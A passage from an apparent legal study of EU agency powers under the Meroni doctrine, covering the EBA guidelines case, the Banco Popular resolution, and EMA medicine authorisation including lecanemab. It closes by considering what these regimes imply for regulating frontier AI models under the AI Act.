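The next major test concerned the European Banking Authority (EBA), ESMA's counterpart for banks. In 2016 the EBA issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products such as mortgages and payment accounts. It recommended, for instance, that banks define their target customers, test products before launch and monitor them afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, but national supervisors and banks must "make every effort to comply", and a supervisor that declines must explain why.

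The French banking supervisor announced in September 2017 that it would comply with the EBA's guidelines. The French banking federation, the FBF, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the announcement, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

In *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice held that nobody can bring an action for annulment against European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines of this kind, because they have no binding legal effects. A national court can still ask the Court of Justice whether they are valid, as the Conseil d'État had done. The judges then applied the 2014 test. The legislature had precisely delineated the EBA's power "on the basis of objective criteria", so the review had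 to be "stringent", even for measures without binding force. Otherwise the EBA could upset the division of powers among the EU's institutions and agencies by issuing advice. The judges had brought back the objective criteria that were missing from the 2014 formula.

Despite the strict language, the Court upheld the guidelines. Most of the directives that the EBA relied on deal with corporate governance, meaning how a bank organises and controls itself, while the guidelines deal with products. Advocate General Michal Bobek considered this a clear mismatch and advised the Court to declare the guidelines invalid. The Court instead relied on a clause that lets the EBA act on matters the legislation does not directly cover, where this is necessary for the consistent and effective application of that legislation. It reasoned that badly designed products can expose a bank to penalties and heavy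 costs, so checking them is part of sound risk management.

Chamon and Nathan de Arriba-Sellier argue that the judgment widened agencies' discretion while claiming to control it. They say the Court took "necessary" to mean useful rather than indispensable, and accepted broad aims, such as protecting consumers and keeping the financial system stable, as objective criteria. It also justified the guidelines partly by an earlier position paper from the EBA and its two sister agencies, which comes close to letting agencies define their own mandates. They add that national supervisors comply with almost 95% of the EBA's guidelines, and that the heads of those supervisors vote on the guidelines, so they can use the agency to enlarge their own powers at home. They conclude that the Court is turning a rule against delegation into a rule about discretion.

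Their criticism of the reasoning is convincing, since it is hard to name a guideline on bank products that would have failed the test as the Court applied it. The ruling's reach is less certain. The Court upheld the guidelines by relying on a clause in the founding laws of the three financial agencies, and an agency without such a clause could not rely on the same argument. A court might also review a binding order to a company more strictly. The EBA (2021) welcomed the judgment as support for its work on misconduct and consumer protection. In December 2021 the Conseil d'État (2021) applied the ruling to the French case and repeated the finding that the guidelines fell within the EBA's powers.

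### Direct supervision by ESMA

On 4 December 2025 the Commission proposed to give ESMA much larger powers. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025) describes three legislative proposals that would move supervision to the EU level and remove barriers to cross-border business. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents a wide-ranging legislative package*, ESMA would directly supervise certain trading platforms, clearing houses (which stand between buyer and seller in a trade), central securities depositories (which record who owns securities) and all crypto-asset service providers. PayTechLaw's *The EU’s Market Integration Package* mentions only "certain" crypto-asset providers, and adds that ESMA would receive a new Executive Board. ESMA (2025) welcomed the plan, which the Council and Parliament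 were due to assess next (DLA Piper, 2025).

Direct supervision differs from Article 28 in ways that matter under Meroni. A supervisor's powers do not lapse after three months, and ESMA would not have to wait for national regulators to fail before acting. The package is vulnerable if the Court's 2014 ruling depended on Article 28 being a last resort, but not if Repasi is right and the drafters defined each power precisely.

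The Commission publicly justifies the package by arguing that EU financial markets remain fragmented and uncompetitive. This argument fits the reasoning that the Court accepted under Article 114, since differences between national supervisors can obstruct the single market. It does little to answer the Meroni objection, because fragmentation justifies moving a power to EU level but not letting an agency use it freely. Mayer Brown found that, since the financial agencies began work, lawmakers had dealt with that problem either by writing criteria and conditions into the law or by requiring an EU institution, typically the Commission, to endorse the agency's decisions. Both methods are also available for the new powers, and a clearing house that loses its authorisation would have reason to check whether the drafters used them.

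### The features that saved Article 28

The Court did not rank the features of Article 28 or say that each was indispensable, so a law that lacks one of them is not automatically invalid. An agency's discretionary power is on firm ground if:

- the legislature created the agency, and those affected can challenge its binding acts in the EU courts;
- the power stays within the limits of the agency's founding law;
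- the legislature has made the basic policy choice, so that the agency decides whether the facts call for a measure and which permitted measure fits;
- the work needs specialised expertise and, often, a quick response;
- the law names the danger that triggers the power, and the Commission can define it further;
- the agency may act only where national authorities have failed to deal with the danger adequately (the most disputed feature);
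- the law limits the agency to particular types of measure;
- the law lists the factors that the agency must weigh, including the harm that its own measure could do;
- the agency must consult another expert body and notify the authorities whose decisions it may override;
- each measure is temporary, and the agency must justify it again to renew it;
- where the law rests on Article 114, the agency's decisions help the member states to apply common rules uniformly.

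## The Single Resolution Board and the Banco Popular decision

The Court accepted ESMA's emergency power over short selling in 2014 because the law set conditions on its use. This is harder to do for failing banks, because somebody has to decide within hours whether to save the business, who loses money and who takes over, and no legislature can write those answers into a law beforehand. So when the EU created an agency for failing banks later that year, it added a safeguard that ESMA's power lacked. The agency draws up the decision, but an institution named in the Treaties must endorse it before it takes effect. The EU first used this procedure in June 2017 on Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, and the lawsuits that followed settled which of the two bodies is responsible for the result.

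### How bank resolution works

When an ordinary company goes bankrupt, a liquidator sells what it owns and pays its creditors, often over several years. Doing this with a bank can cut customers off from their accounts and bring down other banks. Under resolution, a public authority instead takes charge of the failing bank, makes its owners and some of its lenders absorb the losses, and keeps the essential services going. Regulation 806/2014 gives this task to the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency. The Board is responsible for the most important banks in the banking union (mainly the euro countries) and for other cross-border groups.

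Article 18 of the regulation sets three conditions for resolution, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's (CJEU's) *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024* (2024) reproduces along with the facts of the Popular case. The bank must be failing or likely to fail, and there must be no reasonable prospect that private investors or supervisors could prevent this in time. Resolution must also be necessary in the public interest, meaning that ordinary insolvency would serve the aims of resolution less well. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks, normally makes the finding of failure. The Board may make this finding only if it has announced its intention to do so and the ECB has not acted within three days.

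The Board then chooses which tools to use. It can sell the business, move it to a temporary "bridge" bank, or cancel lenders' claims or turn them into shares (a "bail-in"). It can also move assets into a separate vehicle, but only in combination with another tool.

Much of this work is technical, such as estimating what a loan book is worth. But Article 14 lists five aims, including keeping critical services running, preventing contagion and protecting public money. It gives them equal weight and leaves the authorities to balance them in each case. That balancing is very close to what the Court in *Meroni* had said an institution may not delegate.

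### Twenty-four hours to endorse or object

The drafters recognized this difficulty, writing in the regulation's preamble that the Commission and the Council must take part because only EU institutions may establish the Union's resolution policy and some discretion remains in every individual scheme. Under Article 18(7), the Board sends its scheme to the Commission immediately after adopting it, and the Commission then has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary aspects.

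The regulation reserves two points for the Council because they affect national budgets and the stability of whole countries. The Council may object that resolution is not in the public interest, and it may approve or reject a material change in the amount the scheme takes from the bank-funded Single Resolution Fund. The Council acts on either point only if the Commission proposes it within the first 12 hours.

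If the Commission or the Council objects to a resolution scheme, the Board has eight hours to rewrite it in line with their reasons, according to the CJEU's digest of its 2024 judgment on Banco Popular. If the Council finds that resolution is not in the public interest, the bank goes into ordinary insolvency under national law. The Commission also sends a permanent observer to the Board's meetings, who can join the debates and see all the documents, so a scheme should rarely surprise the Commission.

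In January 2014, while the regulation was still being negotiated, it was unclear whether the legislature needed to go this far. Opponents of a strong resolution authority had relied on *Meroni*, and Wolfgang Schäuble, then Germany's finance minister, had argued that the EU had no coercive means to enforce such decisions. Repasi assessed the draft the day after the short-selling judgment and concluded that an agency could receive even discretionary powers over failing banks if four conditions were met. The law had to define the powers clearly, the delegating authority had to effectively control their use, the courts had to be able to review them, and political responsibility had to stay where it was.

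Repasi named Parliament and the Council, but not the Commission, as the institutions that would exercise control. He also thought the powers would fall outside Article 291 TFEU, so the law would not have to let member states supervise their use. The legislature was more cautious, and the preamble expressly involves the Commission and the Council as the institutions that may hold implementing powers under Article 291. Their involvement meets Repasi's condition on political responsibility more directly than parliamentary oversight would have, because a parliamentary committee can question an agency about a bank it has sold but cannot stop the sale.

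### The night of 6 June 2017

In February 2017 Banco Popular disclosed that it needed €5.7 billion in extraordinary provisions and had lost nearly €3.5 billion. Rating agencies downgraded it, its search for a buyer produced no firm offer, and depositors withdrew their money. On 23 May the Board hired the auditing firm Deloitte to value the bank. On 3 June it told the FROB, Spain's bank resolution authority, to approach the five potential buyers from the earlier search. Two declined and the ECB excluded a third, which left Santander and BBVA.

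On Monday 5 June the run became critical. Gore (2019), in *Rushed Popular resolution casts long shadow over Europe's banks*, reports that Popular's request for €1.9 billion in emergency cash reached the Bank of Spain at 8.33 a.m. Popular asked for more that afternoon. The ECB did not object, but the Bank of Spain provided only part of the money and then said it could lend no more.

On 6 June Popular's directors told the ECB that they expected the bank to fail, and the ECB made the formal finding. Deloitte delivered its valuation the same day, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion, a best case of €1.3 billion and a worst case of minus €8.2 billion. BBVA dropped out of the bidding. The FROB had set a midnight deadline for bids, and Santander's offer of one euro arrived at 3.12 a.m. on 7 June.

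The Board adopted its scheme within about two hours. It cancelled all of Popular's shares, which had a nominal value of about €2.1 billion. It then converted Additional Tier 1, the riskier of two classes of debt that banks issue partly to absorb losses, into new shares and cancelled those as well. It converted the safer class, Tier 2, into another set of shares and transferred them to Santander for one euro. In its plan for Popular six months earlier, the Board had preferred a bail-in, but it decided that this no longer suited the circumstances.

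The Commission received the scheme at 5.13 a.m., according to its *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017). It endorsed the scheme the same morning in a decision one page long in the EU's Official Journal. In the key passage, the Commission agrees with the scheme, and in particular with the Board's reasons for finding a public interest. The FROB carried out the sale that day. The Single Resolution Board (2017) announced that it had protected depositors without using public funds.

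### Which body answers in court

Former investors sued, and on 1 June 2022 the General Court dismissed five of their actions in full, as Agence Europe reported in *General Court of EU dismisses appeals against Banco Popular resolution scheme*. In one of them, T-481/17, two foundations challenged only the Board's scheme. The General Court held that they were entitled to do so because the scheme could have binding effects whether or not the Commission endorsed it, but it rejected their arguments on the merits.

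The Commission appealed even though the investors had lost, and it had good grounds for concern about the court's reasoning. If the scheme was binding by itself, an agency had made a highly discretionary decision in its own name, and the legislature's attempt to comply with *Meroni* had failed.

On 18 June 2024 the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, which hears its most important cases, ruled for the Commission in *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (C-551/22 P). The scheme could not enter into force without the Commission's endorsement, so only the endorsement had binding effects and could be challenged. The Court relied largely on *Meroni*. It said agencies may not hold discretion over "the fundamental issues of the policy area concerned", which require reconciling aims that sometimes conflict. Rescuing a bank involves such issues because it means weighing financial stability and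 national budgets against the interests of shareholders and creditors.

The Court also stated that the limits on delegation apply to individual decisions as much as to general rules, because they depend only on how wide the discretion is. An agency would therefore not avoid them by dealing with one company at a time. The Court recalled that the High Authority of the 1950s had kept the power to refuse its approval, and that this had not been enough to prevent a transfer of responsibility. The resolution procedure complies with the limits because the Commission and the Council can replace the Board's assessment with their own, so a Commission veto alone would not be enough.

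The General Court had tried to separate the technical parts of a scheme from the discretionary ones, but the Court of Justice found them "inextricably linked". Whether to sell a bank that night is a discretionary choice, for example, but it depends partly on the technical question of whether the bank's assets cover its debts. The Commission's endorsement therefore covers the whole scheme, and "it is the Commission, and not the SRB, which must answer" for it in court.

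The Court therefore found the foundations' action inadmissible, seven years after the sale. Investors who sue the Commission instead can attack the Board's scheme as part of their case against the endorsement, and the Court treats the Commission as having adopted the Board's facts and reasons. The shareholder Aeris Invest had challenged both acts, so in October 2024 the Court of Justice could examine its complaints about the scheme as part of the challenge to the endorsement, but it dismissed the appeal.

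In November 2023, the General Court rejected another challenge related to the sale, this one to Deloitte's finding that investors would have done no better in ordinary insolvency (Euronews, 2023). The Court of Justice also held that investors who had brought claims against Popular before the resolution could enforce them against Santander (CJEU press release *Banco Popular*, 2025), which makes the price of one euro look less like a bargain.

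### What the Board may decide alone

Not everyone who loses money from a resolution can sue the Commission for endorsing it. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Board arranged the sale of a Croatian bank that belonged to the Russian group Sberbank. The group's Russian parent company challenged both the scheme and the endorsement. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025) dismissed the challenge to the scheme on the ground established in 2024. It also dismissed the challenge to the endorsement, because the parent owned the Croatian bank only through an Austrian subsidiary. The parent had suffered a financial loss, but the decision had not changed its legal rights.

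The case of ABLV, a Latvian bank, raised the harder question of whether the Board needs an endorsement when it decides not to resolve a failing bank. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to designate ABLV a money-laundering concern, and the bank could no longer make payments in dollars. Ten days later the ECB found that it was failing or likely to fail. The Board decided that resolution was not necessary in the public interest, and ABLV argued that the Board had no power to make such a decision. The Grand Chamber upheld the decision on 11 December 2025 (CJEU, *Monthly Case Law Digest*, 2026).

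The Court conceded that Article 18 does not expressly tell the Board what to do when the conditions for resolution are not met. It inferred the power to refuse resolution from the Board's duty to examine those conditions and from the need for transparency, since the authorities have to know how the procedure ended. It found that *Meroni* did not prevent this, because refusing resolution involves less discretion than adopting a resolution scheme, as the Board does not choose any tools, impose any measures or commit any money. The Court added that its 2024 findings concerned only resolution schemes and did not mean that the Board could never adopt a binding act by itself. The Board's chair, Dominique Laboureix, welcomed the confirmation that it can refuse resolution "without further endorsement by other European institutions".

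The distinction is sound for the resolution tools but less convincing for the public interest, where the Board has to judge how much harm an ordinary insolvency would do to depositors and financial stability. The Council can overrule a finding that resolution is in the public interest, but neither the Council nor the Commission has any say when the Board finds that it is not, though the bank's owners may lose just as much. The Court seems to have given more weight to whether a decision imposes measures on a bank than to how debatable the judgment behind it is.

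### A morning's work, or a formality

Banco Popular is a good example for critics of endorsement. The Commission had a few hours at most to consider the final scheme, which relied on a valuation whose best and worst cases were €9.5 billion apart. Its published decision added almost nothing to the Board's reasons. The sale had to go through before the markets opened, so a serious objection could have done more harm than a poor scheme. Chamon's complaint about vetoes, that the Commission lacks the agency's expertise, applies almost as well to a power to rewrite the scheme.

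The Commission took little time to endorse the scheme, but it had an observer at the Board's meetings and could follow the preparations beforehand. More importantly, by endorsing the scheme, the Commission adopted the decision as its own and has to defend it. It cannot tell a court, as the High Authority did in the 1950s, that the figures came from somebody else. Parliament cannot remove the Board, but it can remove the College of Commissioners that endorsed the scheme.

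That answer depends on whether people can see what the Commission endorsed. The Board published a redacted version of the Popular scheme in July 2017 and fuller versions in February and October 2018, but Aeris had to bring its action by September 2017. Aeris complained that it could not work out all the aims of the resolution or why the Board had used the figure of minus €8.2 billion for the write-down. The General Court held that Aeris did not need the confidential passages to defend its rights. Secrecy is hard to avoid when a leak could start a bank run, but it weakens the accountability that endorsement is meant to provide.

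On balance, endorsement was a weak check on the Board's judgment that night but an effective way to assign responsibility for it. The Court's test concerns what the Commission can change, so it would be met even if the Commission approved every scheme without reading it. Endorsement would be a stronger check in a field where the endorsing institution had weeks to consider the file, which is one reason proposals for an AI agency also include it.

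### The German Constitutional Court's conditions

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave its judgment on the banking union on 30 July 2019, before the EU courts had ruled on Banco Popular. The complainants argued that the ECB, as bank supervisor, and the Single Resolution Board exercised public power beyond the reach of German voters, and that this infringed the complainants' right to vote under the German constitution.

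The German court cannot annul an EU regulation. It can, however, bar German authorities from taking part in a measure if the EU has manifestly exceeded the powers that member states conferred on it, in a way that shifts the balance of power between them, or if the measure affects the unamendable core of the German constitution. This is a real risk, because in 2020 the court found that the ECB had exceeded its powers with a bond-buying programme.

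The court rejected the complaints in 2019, but only on a strict reading of the two regulations. The Treaties allow the Council to give the ECB "specific tasks" in supervision. The court accepted the arrangement because it did not transfer all banking supervision to the ECB, and national authorities continued to supervise most of the smaller banks. It had more doubts about the Board, and about whether Article 114 TFEU could support such an agency. It found no manifest breach as long as the Board keeps strictly to the tasks and powers in its regulation.

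The Board's independence raised a separate problem, because governments may not give it instructions, and this weakens the link between voters and its decisions. The court held that such a loss of democratic legitimacy needs a justification and cannot be unlimited. It accepted the loss here because other rules partly make up for it. People can challenge the resolution decisions in court. The Board must account for its work to the European Parliament and the Council, and it sends its annual report to national parliaments, which can also put questions to it and invite its chair to a discussion.

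These conditions overlap with those in *Meroni* but are not the same. An endorsement by the Commission shows which institution is responsible, but a member of the Bundestag, the German parliament, who wants to know why a German bank failed will learn more from the Board's duties to report and answer questions. The requirement that the Board keep strictly to its written powers is also in tension with the ABLV judgment, in which the Court of Justice upheld a power that Article 18 does not expressly mention. But when the Board refuses resolution, the bank falls under national insolvency law, so the unwritten power returns the matter to the member states, and the German court is unlikely to object to that.

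## Medicines: the agency advises and the Commission decides

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which the EU created in 1993, assesses a new medicine and recommends whether to authorise it. The Commission then makes its own decision and may depart from the recommendation. A large enough majority of national governments can block the Commission's decision. The Commission normally has about two months to consider the EMA's scientific opinion, whereas it had a few hours to consider the finished scheme for selling Banco Popular.

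### From application to authorisation

*Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (EUR-Lex consolidated text, 2019) requires companies to have an EU authorisation to sell certain medicines in the EU, including those made with biotechnology. The Commission grants this authorisation, which covers every member state. Companies apply to the EMA, whose Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) must give its opinion within 210 days.

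EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes how the committee uses that time. Two members each lead a team that assesses the company's evidence and writes its own report. The other members review both reports, and by day 120 the committee merges them into one, with a list of questions for the company. The clock then stops, usually for three months, while the company answers. Most of the time, the committee sends a second list by day 180, and the clock stops for another month. With these pauses, an assessment usually takes about a year.

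The committee usually decides by consensus. When it cannot, the majority view becomes its opinion, and the EMA publishes the dissenting opinions with the names of the members who wrote them. A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. Two different members then lead it and look only at the points the company has raised. The company cannot submit new evidence.

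The EMA has 15 days to send its final opinion to the Commission, which has another 15 days to prepare a draft decision. The member states, sitting in a standing committee, then have 22 days to comment in writing, or as few as five in an urgent case. Any of them can ask for a full meeting. Once the committee has finished, the Commission has 15 days to take the final decision. These periods add up to 67 days, the figure the EMA gives for a normal case.

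If the Commission's draft decision differs from the EMA's opinion, the Commission must attach "a detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences". The regulation does not specify how strong those reasons must be. If a member state raises an important scientific question that the opinion did not address, the Commission sends the application back to the EMA.

The Commission can disagree with the EMA, but it has to apply the same criteria. It must refuse a medicine if the company has not properly demonstrated its quality, safety or efficacy. Price is not a criterion, and each member state decides later what it will pay and whether its health system will cover the medicine.

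The EMA acts before the Commission on some measures. If concerns arise about the risks of a medicine already on sale, the agency can order the company to carry out a further safety study. The company can object in writing, and the Commission then confirms or withdraws the order.

The EMA's opinion on an application is not binding, so it raises no problem under *Meroni*, and a company unhappy with the result sues the Commission. Chamon's point about expertise still applies, though. The Commission has no scientific staff comparable to the EMA's network of national experts, so it would struggle to write a detailed scientific disagreement with an EMA opinion, and it rarely departs from one.

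### What the 2026 reform changes

On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a replacement for the 2004 regulation. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, reports that Regulation 2026/2648 enters into force on 23 December and that most of the reform applies from December 2028. The existing procedure continues until then.

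The final compromise text, *Regulation laying down Union procedures* (Council of the European Union, 2026), keeps the order of the steps and shortens most of them.

| Step | 2004 regulation | Compromise text of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee gives its opinion | 210 days | 180 days |
| Company asks for a re-examination | 15 days | 12 days |
| EMA sends the final opinion to the Commission | 15 days | 12 days |
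| Commission prepares a draft decision | 15 days | 12 days |
| Commission takes the final decision after the member states' committee | 15 days | 12 days |
| Commission departs from the opinion | Detailed explanation | Detailed explanation |
| Commission returns the opinion to the EMA | When a member state raises important new scientific questions | Also in other "duly justified cases" |

The last change gives the Commission more room to question the science without having to overrule it. The compromise text also lets the committee consider evidence that did not come from the company, and makes an unfavourable balance between benefits and risks a separate ground for refusal, which the 2004 text does not list. The EMA says it will go from five scientific committees for human medicines to two, with more patients and health professionals on them.

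### Lecanemab, from refusal to authorisation

Lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. It slows decline in people with early Alzheimer's disease, but it can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain. Doctors call these amyloid-related imaging abnormalities because they show up on scans.

In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing Leqembi. It judged that the delay in decline did not outweigh the risk of serious side effects, according to Citeline's *EU Blow For Alzheimer's Drug Leqembi; Eisai To Appeal*. Regulators in the United States, China and Japan had already approved the drug, and pharmaphorum's *EMA experts will look again at Leqembi's safety data* calls the refusal a shock.

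The companies asked for a re-examination, and in November 2024 the committee reversed its opinion. It recommended the drug, but only for patients with one copy or no copy of ApoE4, a gene variant that some people inherit from both parents. EMA's *Leqembi recommended for treatment of early Alzheimer's disease* states that the benefits outweigh the risks in this group. The companies could not submit new data, so the committee reached its new opinion on the same evidence by narrowing the group of patients. This required a scientific judgment about who faces the greatest danger and a judgment about how much danger is acceptable in return for a modest delay in the disease.

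The usual 67 days passed without a decision. According to Alzheimer Europe's *European Commission asks the EMA to consider new safety information on lecanemab* (2025), the companies announced on 31 January 2025 that the Commission had gone back to the committee. The EMA explains that the Commission asked whether safety information that had emerged since November required a new opinion, and whether the risk-reduction measures were worded clearly enough to work. At the end of February the committee stood by its opinion.

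The Commission then took its draft to the standing committee, and on 1 April it emerged that it had referred the draft to the Appeal Committee, as The Pharma Letter's *EC refers lecanemab decision to Appeal Committee* (2025) reported. The referral implies that the draft did not win a qualified majority in the standing committee. Under the EU's general rules on implementing acts, a draft needs that majority to pass, meaning the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If a draft concerning human health gets no qualified majority either way, the Commission cannot adopt it at that stage but can refer it to the Appeal Committee, where governments send more senior representatives. Only a qualified majority against the draft can stop it there.

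The Commission authorised lecanemab on 15 April 2025, about five months after the agency's positive opinion. This means that member states had reached no qualified majority for authorisation in the standing committee and none against it in the Appeal Committee, which left the decision to the Commission.

While the appeal was pending, the patient federation Alzheimer Europe (2025) opposed any refusal. It objected to overturning a scientific evaluation for what might be "political and socio-economic reasons", when Europe's own agency had found that the benefits outweighed the risks. The objection is partly right, because the regulation's criteria do not include sparing national health budgets. But if the Commission had concluded that a modest delay did not justify the risk of brain bleeds, and had explained why, it would have been making a kind of judgment that the EU courts have held does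 not belong to scientists alone.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The leading case concerns animal feed. Farmers used to add the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Health authorities feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making some human infections harder to treat. In December 1998 the Council withdrew the authorisation, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, sued and lost on every point. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the company had alleged, among other things, errors in assessing and managing the risk, misuse of the precautionary principle and failure to give proper reasons.

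In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, gave experts the task of assessing risk, meaning how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. It left the politically responsible institution to decide what level of risk society should accept and what to do if the product exceeds it.

*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that the authorities must obtain a scientific assessment before they take a preventive measure in a complex field. They must entrust it to experts whose advice meets standards of "excellence, independence and transparency". When the data are insufficient for a full assessment, the authorities may still act as a precaution, but the experts must at least tell them, based on the best available science, whether the risk may have exceeded the acceptable level. A purely hypothetical risk does not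 justify a preventive measure.

The institution also may not simply ignore advice it dislikes. In Pfizer's case, the Council was free to depart from its committee's opinion, but the Court expected it to give specific reasons of a scientific quality comparable to that of the opinion. The Council could point to other expert reports and to recent research from Denmark. The Court's standard fills the gap in the medicines regulation, which requires an explanation but sets no standard for its quality.

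The Court also explained why experts do not make the final decision. Members of a scientific committee have scientific legitimacy, but they are not elected and no parliament can remove them, and scientific legitimacy alone is not enough to justify exercising public authority. One of the three judges was Koen Lenaerts, whose 1993 article had helped to bring *Meroni* into the debate about agencies. The two judgments support each other, since *Meroni* prevents an institution from handing its policy choices to an outside body and *Pfizer* describes what the institution must still do after an expert body has finished its work.

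In practice, the line between advising and deciding is less clear. *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, an article about how EU courts handle scientific uncertainty, cites scholarship on the blurred boundary between assessing and managing risk, and a 2023 judgment on how precaution can already influence the experts' assessment. When the CHMP concluded that lecanemab's benefits did not outweigh its risks, it had already decided how much risk was worth taking, a decision that *Pfizer* reserves for the politically responsible institution. The Commission can revisit that decision, but it has to start from the CHMP's opinion.

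*Pfizer* also concerned an institution that was stricter than its experts, and that institution could rely on the precautionary principle. An institution that wanted to allow a product its experts considered dangerous could not, and would have to show that the experts had overestimated the danger or overlooked a benefit.

### Checking the decision against the science

A court of three lawyers cannot repeat a clinical assessment, but it can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. The leading example for medicines concerns appetite suppressants. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary for journalists, *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*, the Commission agreed with the EMA's committee in 1996 and limited treatment with these drugs to three months because longer use carried serious risks. Within that limit, it considered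 them effective enough for their benefits to outweigh their risks. On 9 March 2000 it ordered their withdrawal, relying on new conclusions the committee had issued in 1999.

Artegodan, a German company that sold one of the drugs, and several other manufacturers sued. In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals. It said judges may not replace the committee's scientific view with their own. They check whether the committee worked properly, whether its opinion is consistent, and whether the reasons show a comprehensible link between the evidence and the conclusion. If the Commission bases its decision on a flawed opinion, the decision is flawed too.

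The Court found that the committee had no important new data in 1999 but had changed its standard, and now expected obesity drugs to work over the long term. The law allowed the authorities to withdraw a medicine that had turned out to be harmful or ineffective, and in the Court's view, applying a new standard to old data did not show either. The companies could expect to keep their authorisations until the evidence changed.

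This part of the judgment is well known but has limited authority, because the Court of Justice did not rule on the change of standard when the Commission appealed. The Court of First Instance had also held that the Commission had no power to order these withdrawals, because the drugs had national authorisations and the EU procedure did not cover them. In 2003 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on that ground alone. The EU courts have nevertheless often used the test of a comprehensible link in later cases about medicines.

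### Experts with competing interests

Checking the EMA's opinion is of little use if the people who wrote it had an interest in the result. In 2018 the French company D&A Pharma applied for authorisation of Hopveus, a drug to treat alcohol dependence. The Commission refused it on the EMA's advice, and the General Court dismissed the company's action. Lexis+'s *Court of Justice finds that scientific experts' conflicts of interest meant refusal* reports that on 14 March 2024 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and quashed the refusal because some of the experts the EMA had consulted had conflicts of interest.

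The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) summarises the rule in that case, C-291/22 P. The EMA has a duty of "objective impartiality", and the company does not have to prove that a particular expert was biased. The expert's work on a rival product can be enough to raise a legitimate doubt about impartiality. Van Bael & Bellis' *Court of Justice of European Union Clarifies Impartiality Requirements for Experts* (2024) adds that the EMA had broken its own procedural guidelines. The Court annulled the Commission's decision, although the fault was the agency's.

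The judgment affected lecanemab within days. The EMA's advisory group on neurology had met to discuss the drug on 11 March, three days before the ruling, and on 22 March Eisai announced that the agency had annulled the group's advice. Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* attributes the annulment to the judgment and not to anything about the drug. The companies had to wait longer for an opinion because the agency could no longer rely on its advisers.

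Strict conflict-of-interest rules are harder to follow where few people understand the subject. According to Lexis+, this is likely to be a problem with rare diseases, where most of the qualified doctors also advise drug companies or run their trials. Under the preamble to the February 2026 compromise text, if only people with competing interests have the necessary expertise, the EMA could let them submit observations before it finishes the assessment, but they could not take part in the discussions or the decision. The EMA would still have access to their knowledge, but the remaining members would have to judge observations on a subject they may know less well.

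### How much of this fits AI

Nobody may sell a drug like lecanemab in the EU until the Commission authorises it, and the company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective. The AI Act lets companies release a model without prior authorisation. If the Commission wants a model withdrawn, it has to make the case itself, so doubt favours the company. An AI agency with the EMA's committees but no authorisation requirement would be much weaker than the EMA, because companies have to give the EMA their data before they can sell their product.

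The evidence also differs. Eisai and Biogen could compare treated patients with patients on a placebo, using a scale of memory and daily functioning that regulators accept. There is no agreed scale for the model that can help a novice break into hospital networks. The testers choose the replica network and the novice, and the company may change the safeguards a week later. Experts could still report how often the model succeeded, how far they trust the figure and what they did not test. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission could act on such an incomplete assessment if the danger were more than hypothetical. The comprehensible link that *Artegodan* requires would be harder to show, because someone would first have to explain what one success in two hundred attempts means for a hospital.

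Testers of AI models often revise their methods, so a model that passed one test might later fail a stricter one without having changed. The company could then cite *Artegodan* to argue that the regulator had only changed the standard. But a company that never needed an authorisation has none to protect, and a stricter test that uncovers a previously unknown ability produces new data, which the committee in 1999 did not have. The argument would be strongest if the test results stayed the same and only the pass mark changed.

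Timing is a more practical obstacle. A 210-day assessment and a decision 67 days later would take longer than some companies take to replace a frontier model. The reform shortens the assessment by 30 days, which would barely help. The medicines procedure best suited to a fast-moving product is the one for safety studies after authorisation, in which the agency orders further work immediately and the Commission later confirms or withdraws the order.

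The duty to explain a departure from expert advice would be the easiest part of the medicines system to copy, and it would not require a new agency. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the only outside opinions the Commission can now depart from are alerts by the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The legislature could require an outside opinion before any order to withdraw a model. A non-binding opinion would raise no *Meroni* problem, and a company or a member of Parliament could then compare the experts' findings with the Commission's decision.

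Finding independent experts might be the hardest part. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to work there or hope to. Under the 2024 judgment, a court could annul the Commission's order because one of the testers had recently worked for a competitor, even if the tests were sound. The company would not have to prove that the tester was biased.

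## The AI Office's powers over frontier models and their first use in 2026

AI companies can release a model without authorisation, so the Commission has to find out which models are dangerous. The AI Act lets it classify a model, test it and question the company that makes it. Orders under Article 93 and fines under Article 101 come later. The earlier steps determine which companies have the heaviest duties and what evidence the Commission will have if it must defend an order in court.

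### How a model enters the strictest class

The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. *Article 51* of the AI Act includes any model with "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises whenever a company releases a model that surpasses them. Testers must apply it with appropriate technical tools, but the Act does not specify which ones.

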